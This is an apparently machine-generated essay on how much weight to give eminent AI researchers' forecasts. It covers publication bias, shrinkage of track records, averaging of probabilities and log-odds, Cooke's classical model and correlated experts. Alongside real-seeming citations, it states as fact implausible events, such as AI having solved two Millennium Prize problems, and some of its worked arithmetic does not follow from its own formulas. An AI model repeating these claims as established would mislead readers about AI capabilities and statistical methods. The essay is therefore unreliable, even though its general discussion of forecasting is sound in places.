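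Only one result favours eminence, and it comes from cancer research. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) found that scientists with a higher h-index, a measure that combines papers and citations, were more accurate at predicting whether experiments would replicate. Those with more knowledge of the specific topic were less accurate. On average, the forecasters gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five finished replications did. When every replication fails, the most sceptical forecasters get the best scores, whatever they know. The eminent scientists may have had better judgement, or they may just have trusted published results less.

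### Distinction or a record of accuracy

Past accuracy is the obvious alternative if reputation is a poor way to find good forecasters. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people through a two-year tournament with 199 events and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent. The better forecasters tended to have high cognitive ability, political knowledge and an open mind.

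There is little good evidence that proven forecasters beat experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) reviewed every study they could find and were disappointed by both the number and the quality. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, still unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

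The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%. A formula had that lead over the analysts. It combined many people's forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The forecasts it used came mostly from ordinary forecasters, and the researchers chose it as the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, in which participants trade on outcomes. When the forecasters also used a prediction market, the two groups did about equally well. A plain average of the forecasters' predictions was notably worse than the analysts' forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecasters, has since said that it has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

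This is weak support for preferring generalists with good records to specialists. It helps even less with choosing among specialists, because the review treats experts as one group. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, saw forecasting platforms mainly as a more reliable way to identify real experts than checking for a PhD. DellaVigna and Pope's results fit that view better than they fit the idea of a contest between experts and outsiders.

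### Prominent people in AI surveys

AI surveys provide some evidence of what eminent researchers expect, but almost none of how accurate they are. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One group was the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 of whom replied. Their median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2050, compared with 2040 for people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. Members of the Greek AI association also gave a median of 2050, so the later date was not unique to the highly cited.

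Murphy and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The researchers who answered had fewer citations and less time in the field than those who did not, and researchers with either trait tended to expect human-level AI sooner. If highly cited researchers do expect it later, nobody can yet say whether they are right. But someone with the individual answers could check whether researchers with more citations made more accurate forecasts about the particular tasks in the survey.

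The LEAP panel includes 12 people from TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024. Murphy and colleagues group them with the panel's other computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts. There is no separate accuracy result for the 12, and one would be only a rough guide to the accuracy of eminent researchers, because the lists also include executives and campaigners.

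Twelve people are also too few. Suppose that accuracy scores vary by one standard deviation from person to person. The standard error of the difference between the 12 and the other 327 experts is then

√(1/12 + 1/327) = 0.29 standard deviations,

so a gap of less than about 0.6 could easily be chance. The groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed by much less than that.

The panel's forecasts could be used to test whether more-cited scientists are more accurate. Murphy and colleagues have citation counts for about 72 of the panel's 76 computer scientists. The median is 7,100, and ten of the 76 are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. With 72 people, a correlation between citations and accuracy of about 0.23 or more would be statistically significant. The panel's first questions fell due at the end of 2025, so the institute could start to check for one. Sarma and colleagues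 hope that repeated surveys of the same people will show which experts change their forecasts appropriately in response to new evidence.

### What an eminent researcher might know

In principle, eminent researchers should understand better how AI works and what holds it back. The Arb review gave a 40% chance that expertise gives a significant advantage in complex fields such as machine learning. The AI specialists in the persuasion tournament did have an advantage over the superforecasters. But they were domain experts of many kinds, and the advantage may not keep growing as researchers become more eminent. Tetlock, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that knowledge reaches "the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns" disconcertingly quickly. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, that point came before the end of a doctorate.

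Heads of laboratories also know about unpublished results. But Demis Hassabis presumably knew as much about his own company's first drug as about his team's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and his date for the drug was much less accurate. In Tetlock's study, access to classified information made no measurable difference to accuracy. The commenter on the Arb review also cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information, so an insider's hints may impress listeners more than they should. Private knowledge probably helps most with forecasts for the next few months, since most of what an insider knows will be public long before a ten-year forecast's deadline.

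Eminence can also be a handicap if a scientist earned it by defending one theory for decades. Tetlock's hedgehogs did worse on questions in their own field than outside it, while foxes did better in theirs. He also told foreign-policy experts about imaginary new evidence, randomly varying which side it favoured. They became sceptical only when it went against their own views, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Machine-learning researchers can run experiments, which foreign-policy experts mostly cannot, so a wrong theory of AI should be harder to defend. But experiments usually test what a system can do now, and a theory about what it will never do can survive them for years.

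Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but AI researchers get little feedback on their predictions of when something will happen. A new training method works or fails within weeks, while a ten-year prediction takes ten years to check. A forty-year career has room for only four such predictions if each is made after the last has been checked. When Herbert Simon made his 1960 prediction about machines doing all human work, his earlier chess forecast still had seven years to run.

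Finally, a scientist's knowledge may be out of date by the time they win prizes. This explanation sounds plausible and fits the small advantage of assistant professors, but it cannot explain the early failed predictions about AI. Turing, Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky were all between 30 and 46 when they made theirs, and they were doing some of the most advanced work in the field.

### Choosing a method and naming a date

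The best argument for listening to eminent researchers is that many of them have chosen research directions well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s, when most AI researchers preferred other methods. Nearly every leading AI system now uses them, so a funding agency that had followed the three researchers' advice in 2005 would have done very well.

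Selection explains some of this. If ten groups each back a different method and one method wins, its backers will look far-sighted even if all ten groups were guessing. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says hedgehogs are over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions, although they are right less often than foxes overall.

The pioneers' later choices are a fairer test because the pioneers were already well known when they made them. In 2014 Bengio's group introduced attention, a way for a network to pick out the most relevant words in a text, and today's language models depend on it. Hinton proposed capsule networks in 2017 as an improvement on the standard way of recognising images, but they never caught on. One great success in two attempts is an excellent record for speculative research, though two cases can't establish much about either man.

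Predicting when a method will succeed requires different knowledge from choosing the more promising method. To say when neural networks will outperform radiologists, a researcher has to estimate how quickly computing power and medical data will grow, and how hard the radiologist's job is. DellaVigna and Pope point to psychological evidence that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. Their online workers, for example, ranked the incentives correctly but misjudged the level of effort. Tetlock makes a related distinction in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, where he says that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions but not very good at forecasting.

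Hinton's remark about radiologists fits this division. He was right that deep learning would become the main method for analysing scans by computer, but his date was wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) also marks the prediction as missed. Turing's advice to teach machines likewise held up better than his date for the imitation game. Claude Shannon got both the method and the timing right when he wrote about simulating nerve cells.

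LeCun is a harder case because his claim about language models and the moving table was an undated judgement about what a method can do, on a subject close to his own research. It soon proved wrong. A scientist's good research judgement in one decade does not guarantee good judgement in the next.

He and Hinton now disagree in public about how far language models can go. They won the same prize for closely related work, so a listener can't use their eminence to choose between them.

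## Which predictions reach the public

Hinton and LeCun argue in public, so people can hear both of them, but most AI researchers never publish a date for anything. A prediction becomes public only if a researcher chooses to make it and an editor or interviewer thinks it worth printing, and it lasts only if someone remembers it after the deadline. Some beliefs are more likely than others to get through each of these stages.

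### Who speaks

Most of the forecasts in the best-known collection of dates for human-level AI came from three sources. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' cleaned-up version of the MIRI dataset by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who talked on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these sources supplied 46 forecasts, or 71%. Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, but subtracting 46 from 65 leaves 19.

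The median of the 65 forecasts is a poor guide to what AI researchers believed. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for MIRI, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the 1990s circle. MIRI also created LessWrong, the forum that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set, and he found several forecasts that the collection missed. Kruel asked everyone roughly the same questions, so his interviews are a little like a survey, but his subjects included a historian and a neurobiologist as well as Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg.

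AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why predictions that human-level AI will come soon are published more often than predictions that it is far off. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, so a researcher who expects nothing dramatic for a century has little to write about. A researcher who expects human-level AI in ten years is also more likely to worry about it, and publishers probably prefer worrying books.

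Late dates can also go unrecorded because of how a discussion is framed. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five will describe a world without it, and nobody will record that as a prediction. If each author has the middle of a decade in mind, the median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the five recorded dates is 2025. In a real example, the original MIRI dataset included Ray Kurzweil's side of the bet on a machine passing the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitch Kapor's.

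Researchers who work directly on human-level AI are more optimistic than other AI researchers and make more public predictions than their numbers would suggest. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, they made 13 of the dataset's 41 statements since 2000, and their typical predicted date is about two decades earlier than other AI researchers'.

At least one filter works the other way, toward later dates. Most scientists with famous predictions studied in Europe or North America. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found that researchers who had been undergraduates in North America expected machines to beat people at every task in 74 years, while those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it in 30. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a gap of only 11 years between researchers from Asia and everyone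 else.

### What the press prints

A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. The rest described how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. Muehlhauser considers the opening an unfounded hook. The researchers in the article were mostly cautious, but a reader who remembered only the first lines would have thought they were optimists.

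After a dramatic event, journalists look for people who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about such economists from the years around the 2008 financial crisis, including "Dr. Doom" in *The New York Times* and "He told us so" in *The Guardian*. Readers credited these economists with superior foresight, although they could infer little from one correct prediction about how many false alarms came before it.

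### When a correct call is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments, and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from *The Wall Street Journal*. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

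One analyst, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two periods before that success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right. In the invented example below, a breakthrough happens in one year out of 20, and 100 forecasters say each year whether one is coming.

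| | Careful forecasters | Bold forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of predicting a breakthrough when one is coming | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of predicting one when none is coming | 1% | 50% |
| Share of all years they get right | 95% | 50% |
| Number who correctly predict a given breakthrough | 8 | 10 |
| Share of their breakthrough predictions that come true | 34% | 5% |

The bold forecasters are guessing by coin toss, but they make up ten of the 18 people who correctly predict the breakthrough. A forecaster picked at random from the whole group has an 80% chance of being careful, while one picked from those 18 has only a 44% chance. Among those who also make a second correct prediction, the chance falls to 14%.

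The result depends on how visible the event is in advance. If careful forecasters spotted 60% of breakthroughs instead of 10%, a correct call would count slightly in the forecaster's favour. Denrell makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, because Silver was saying what many others said, only more precisely. Some recent AI progress was also visible in advance, since anyone could plot the benchmark scores. Eric Schmidt was right about mathematics and wrong about programmers, a record that looks more like the bold column.

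Lerch and colleagues show that people who check forecasts only after extreme events can badly misjudge the forecasters. They simulated one forecaster who used the available information perfectly and another who added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge bias when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the biased one's was 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster's average error was 1.16, lower than the perfect forecaster's 1.35.

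Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. That means collecting every prediction of a breakthrough and counting how many came true. The last row of the table does this for the invented example, and the careful forecasters do much better on it.

Knowing that examples are biased may not stop them from influencing people. In the experiment reported in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who saw the graduates, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

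The early AI predictions that people remember are mainly the ones that failed. Muehlhauser finds that people commonly exaggerate the hype in the best-known early quotations, as with the one sentence quoted from Simon's passage on work in 1980. Cautious predictions make much duller anecdotes. Claude Shannon, for example, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if it ever came up at all. Readers who know only the anecdotes will think the pioneers were wrong more often than they were, and may dismiss today's researchers too quickly.

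### Money

The heads of AI companies have been saying that human-level AI is two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They have an obvious incentive to predict early dates, which help attract investors. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He was talking about academics seeking grants, who probably had less incentive to exaggerate than a company raising billions.

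There is fairly good evidence that company heads' predictions are more than salesmanship. Company heads see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and they have overestimated recent progress by less than most other groups have underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters, who have no AI products to sell, had also raised their expectations by the spring of 2026. Company heads may also have started their companies because they already expected human-level AI soon. Separating salesmanship from belief would require comparing the leaders' public dates with those in their internal plans, which outsiders can't see. Their predictions still deserve some weight, but a date given during a fundraising round deserves less than the same date in a document that investors won't read.

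### Warnings

A scientist may warn of a danger hoping to prevent it. If governments act on Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs and save those jobs, his prediction will look wrong. Nobody can score such a prediction fairly without knowing what would have happened if governments had not acted.

Warnings also make sense at low probabilities. If a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution, that threshold is 1%. Scientists can also be punished for failing to warn. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists were later cleared. Tichy points out that a doomsayer suffers little when a predicted disaster fails to arrive. A reader who takes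 a warning to mean "more likely than not" may therefore be assuming a higher probability than the speaker did.

There is some evidence that people who expect human-level AI sooner also worry more about it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences on artificial general intelligence put the average chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited AI authors put it at 8%. The conference group also expected human-level machines ten years earlier. But they gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome too, 28% against 20%. They seem to have expected AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad, which looks more like sincere belief than a campaign.

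### Defending one's own research

Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and found no relevant correlation between respondents' choices and the dates they gave. The survey therefore gives no evidence that researchers predict early success for the methods they favour. Respondents did disagree sharply about the approaches. For example, 46% of the conference group chose copying a whole brain in software, while none of the most-cited authors did.

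This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But respondents said which methods they believed in, not which they had built a career on, and with 170 people spread over 17 options, the survey could detect only a large effect. The charge can still fit individual scientists. Rodney Brooks, who builds robots, was too optimistic about robots and did not foresee language models.

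### Dating AI within one's own lifetime

Another suspicion is that people predict transformative technologies will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly had heard from Brooks that the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people could upload their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70, and they matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

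Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the speaker's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. Some of these would be coincidences, since a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 might say "twenty years" for unrelated reasons.

The correlation between age and predicted wait is a cleaner test. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1. In the MIRI dataset it was −0.017. The 2016 survey doesn't support the law either. The predicted wait was about 10% longer for each standard deviation of seniority, whereas the law implies a shorter wait, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers' citation counts also made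 no clear difference to their predicted dates, which weakens the case for the pattern that Murphy and colleagues drew from the same survey.

The law may still hold for uploading, which really would offer an escape from death. For human-level AI, the evidence is against it.

There is more support for a related suspicion, that predictors tend to put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 (36%) put it between 16 and 25 years away, a count that doesn't depend on their mislabelled column for expertise. The LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions* suggests that predictors choose such dates because they get credit now and the audience forgets before the deadline. But the same cluster would appear if researchers were sincere and the press found "twenty years" exciting enough to print and distant enough to believe. Legg, at least, doesn't fit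 the cynical explanation, because he has let his date come closer instead of moving it back.

### Public statements beside surveys

Surveys include people who would never have volunteered a date, so comparing their answers with public statements should show how much selection affects the predictions the public hears. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the survey dates were up to two decades later, though it puts the typical difference at a decade or less. The comparison was rough and controlled for almost nothing.

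Differences between surveys can be much larger. In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked the field's fiftieth anniversary, and the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2045 for Nobel-level research by machines. The wording explains some of the difference, since "every aspect" is a demanding standard, but the choice of conference probably matters more.

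Survey results also depend on who replies and which answers are counted. The conference group made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited and 42% of those who replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that this had made the predicted date earlier, and polled a wider range of specialists. His AI experts gave a median of 2061, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which the chance would reach 90%, 28 of the 170 respondents answered "never", and the published averages exclude those answers.

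Eminent researchers may be less likely to fill in questionnaires. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 survey had lower h-indexes than non-respondents, and were more likely to work at universities than in companies. In the 2016 survey, the two groups differed little in citations and seniority. So surveys keep the most outspoken researchers from dominating, but they may under-represent the scientists with the most access to unpublished systems.

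### What a reader can correct

Adding about a decade to a date given publicly before the present AI boom produces a better estimate of what the speaker's colleagues thought, but not necessarily of when the event will happen. For example, moving Demis Hassabis's date for a Millennium problem from 2026 towards the surveyed researchers' 2054 would have made it less accurate.

Other corrections are safer. A reader can look up everything a scientist predicted in a given period before judging the one famous success, and can record both the sceptic's and the optimist's side of every bet. The reader can also list warnings with no stated probability separately from forecasts.

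The number of researchers who said nothing is much harder to correct for. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years. Suppose that these optimists were three times as likely as the others to publish a prediction, which is an invented figure. Their share of published predictions would then have been

(3 × 0.27) / (3 × 0.27 + 0.73) = 53%.

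Someone who read only the published predictions would have thought that most of the field expected success by 1992. To get from 53% back to 27%, the reader would need to know the factor of three, and nobody has measured that factor for any period. It may also differ between famous scientists, whom journalists call regardless of their views, and obscure ones, who have to say something striking to get a call.

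## Turning a track record into a weight

A reader who has gathered all of a scientist's predictions, including the failures, still has to decide how much weight to give the record. This mostly means discounting it, because a short record reflects a lot of luck and famous researchers know many of the same things.

### Allowing for luck

Suppose a scientist makes five predictions of a kind that colleagues get right half the time, and all five come true. The measured hit rate is 100%, which is 50 percentage points above the average. Statisticians would pull it back towards the average, a correction they call shrinkage. With n scored predictions, they keep a share

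n/(n + k)

of the measured difference. One can think of k as a number of average predictions added to everybody's record. If k is 50, the scientist's five hits join 50 imaginary predictions, 25 of them correct. The estimated hit rate is then 30 out of 55, or 55%, which is barely better than average.

The right value of k depends on how much luck there is in one prediction compared with how much people differ in skill:

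k = (variance due to luck in one prediction) / (variance in skill between people).

A prediction with an even chance of coming true has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the standard deviation of scientists' true hit rates is seven percentage points, k is 0.25/0.07², or about 50. Nobody has measured that spread well for eminent AI researchers, so it makes sense to try several values.

| Spread of true hit rates | k | Share kept after 5 predictions | After 30 | After 100 |
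|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 17% | 55% | 80% |
| 7 points | 50 | 9% | 38% | 67% |
| 5 points | 100 | 5% | 23% | 50% |

Forecasting tournaments suggest that k is at least in the tens. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), the original superforecasters earned the title over seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions. Even 100 questions may be too few for a close comparison. In the simulations in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time after that many questions. According to a calculation in *Brier Score*, someone whose long-run average is 0.21 can score 0.16 over 30 questions by luck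 alone.

For a scientist with four or five famous predictions, the exact k hardly matters, because the expected score keeps at most 17% of the difference between the scientist's record and the average. If each claim gets a probability of 90%, Herbert Simon's four failures give him an average Brier score of 0.81, and Claude Shannon's two successes give him 0.01. The ten clearly right or wrong claims from 1950 to 2000 average 0.57. With a k of 50, Simon's next prediction has an expected score of 0.59, and Shannon's has 0.55. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.04, and even this may be too generous to Shannon, whose questions were easier.

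Rodney Brooks's seven correct predictions justify even less additional weight. They give him no advantage over a baseline that always predicts "no change," and 70 more predictions of the same sort would still give him none.

Tournament organisers can score forecasters before outcomes are known by measuring how far each forecast is from the crowd's. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank such measures just behind past accuracy as signs of skill, and expertise last of the five kinds of measure they compare. The method is risky for judging eminent researchers because it penalises anyone who disagrees with the crowd and turns out to be right. In 2025 it would have penalised a mathematician who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem within a year.

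### What to average

Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the first method with an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

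Supporters of log-odds reply that one can rescale the results to add up to 100%. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. Averaging on the log scale and rescaling gives 75%, 15% and 10%. The first outcome gains because each expert has nearly ruled out one of the other two. The objection to rescaling is that it makes the forecast for one event depend on whether anybody asked about the others.

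The two methods differ most when somebody gives an extreme forecast. If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a trillion, averaging the probabilities gives 5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about one in three million. With log-odds, a scientist who says "never" and means 0% would bring the combined forecast down to 0%, whatever everyone else thought. With probabilities, one forecast that is far too high can dominate the average. A commenter on *Average probabilities* imagines nine people who correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The average is 1%, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying.

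Averaging probabilities makes sense if one expert has the right theory and the reader can't tell which, as with Hinton and LeCun on language models. Averaging log-odds works better if some experts have later information than others, as laboratory heads do when they have seen next year's system. Another commenter simulated this situation and found that the better-informed experts tended to make the more extreme forecasts, so giving those forecasts more influence helped. The same commenter notes that averaging log-odds or taking the median also works better for Metaculus forecasts, at least on yes-or-no questions. A sensible default is to raise any forecast below 1% to 1%, lower any above 99% to 99%, and then average the log-odds.

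### Cooke's test questions

Scientists with few scored predictions could quickly build a longer record by answering test questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to do this in the late 1980s. His "classical model" has since helped assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the method works. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer should fall between the lowest and highest values nine times in ten.

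The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss at least three answers out of ten about 7% of the time, and at least five about 0.2% of the time. The score also depends on how often the truth falls above and below the expert's middle value. An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which rewards narrow ones. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles the information score. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. It then averages the experts' full probability distributions using these weights.

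There is fairly good evidence that performance weights beat equal weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study, and performance weights did better on the remaining questions in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used more data and found that they did better in 42 of 49, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Cooke and his colleagues also shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel. Accuracy varied much more between experts on the real panels than on the shuffled ones, so the good experts were not just lucky.

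Smaller and earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) compared performance weights, equal weights and the single best expert on up to 40 studies, and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the questions used to set them. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the larger tests, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

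About 14 test questions can separate good experts from bad ones, while forecasting tournaments need 100, partly because some experts are extremely overconfident. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were well calibrated. When people differ this much, k is small and a short test is enough, but it would not be enough to rank two careful forecasters.

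Asking experts for ranges improves accuracy more than weighting the experts does. Cooke and colleagues compared several ways of producing a single best estimate. A plain average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted estimate, and 1.46 times as far as an equally weighted combination of the full distributions. The weights therefore improved the estimate by a factor of only 1.65/1.46, or 1.13. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, while the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions both had middle values close to the true answer, 200.

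Someone could test eminent AI researchers in the same way, by asking them to spend an afternoon giving ranges for 14 quantities, such as next year's benchmark scores, chip sales and company revenues. The results would reveal more about a laureate's calibration than most laureates' entire public records do, but they would not show whether the laureate can forecast ten years ahead.

### Counting shared information once

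Ten experts who have read the same papers are worth fewer than ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula. If n equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of forecasters is

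n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate.

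Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent forecasters. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than two. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a decision-maker can't make up for the lost information just by adding experts. Similarly, *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found that accuracy on Metaculus improved only slowly once a question had ten forecasters.

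Measured correlations are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite figures of 0.60 for managers at *Time* magazine who forecast advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These may exaggerate the problem, because the formula needs the correlation between errors, and forecasts can also agree because they are right. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, estimated something closer to this from 40 expert panels, by looking at where the true answer fell within each expert's distribution. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes ten experts worth about 2.2 independent ones.

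Nobody knows how closely AI researchers' errors are correlated, but the correlation is probably high among heads of laboratories, who watch the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. An eleventh forecaster from the same group would raise the effective number of forecasters from 1.82 to 1.83, while an equally accurate one whose errors were independent would raise it to 2.82, with suitable weights. So after hearing from Hinton on whether software would replace radiologists, a listener in 2016 would have learned more from Keith Dreyer, who knew the job, than from another expert on neural networks.

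### Pushing the average further

If several people reach similar conclusions from separate evidence, the combined forecast should be more confident than any individual forecast. *Average probabilities* gives a simple example. Two experts start by giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence favors the event not happening by three to one. Together, the evidence favors it not happening by nine to one, so the combined forecast should be 10%.

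Forecasters call this push "extremizing". Its proper size depends on the effective number of forecasters, m. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the base rate that everyone started from, and let L be the average of the forecasters' log-odds. If they are well calibrated and their evidence has normally distributed errors, the combined forecast has log-odds of

L₀ + m(L − L₀).

Suppose ten forecasters all say 60% and the base rate is 50%. If their evidence is independent, m is 10 and the combined forecast is 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 68%, and if they all rely on the same evidence, it stays at 60%.

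Forecasts should be pushed away from the base rate, but many methods push them away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. In the example with two experts at 25%, a base rate of 10% would make their forecasts evidence for the event, and the combined forecast would be 50%.

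This difference matters a great deal for AI breakthroughs. The LEAP experts' median forecast for a Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2027 was 10%, just above the base rate of 9%. AI solved two of the problems shortly afterward. Doubling the forecast's log-odds, which pushes it away from 50%, would have lowered it to about 1%, while doubling its distance from the base rate would have raised it to 11%.

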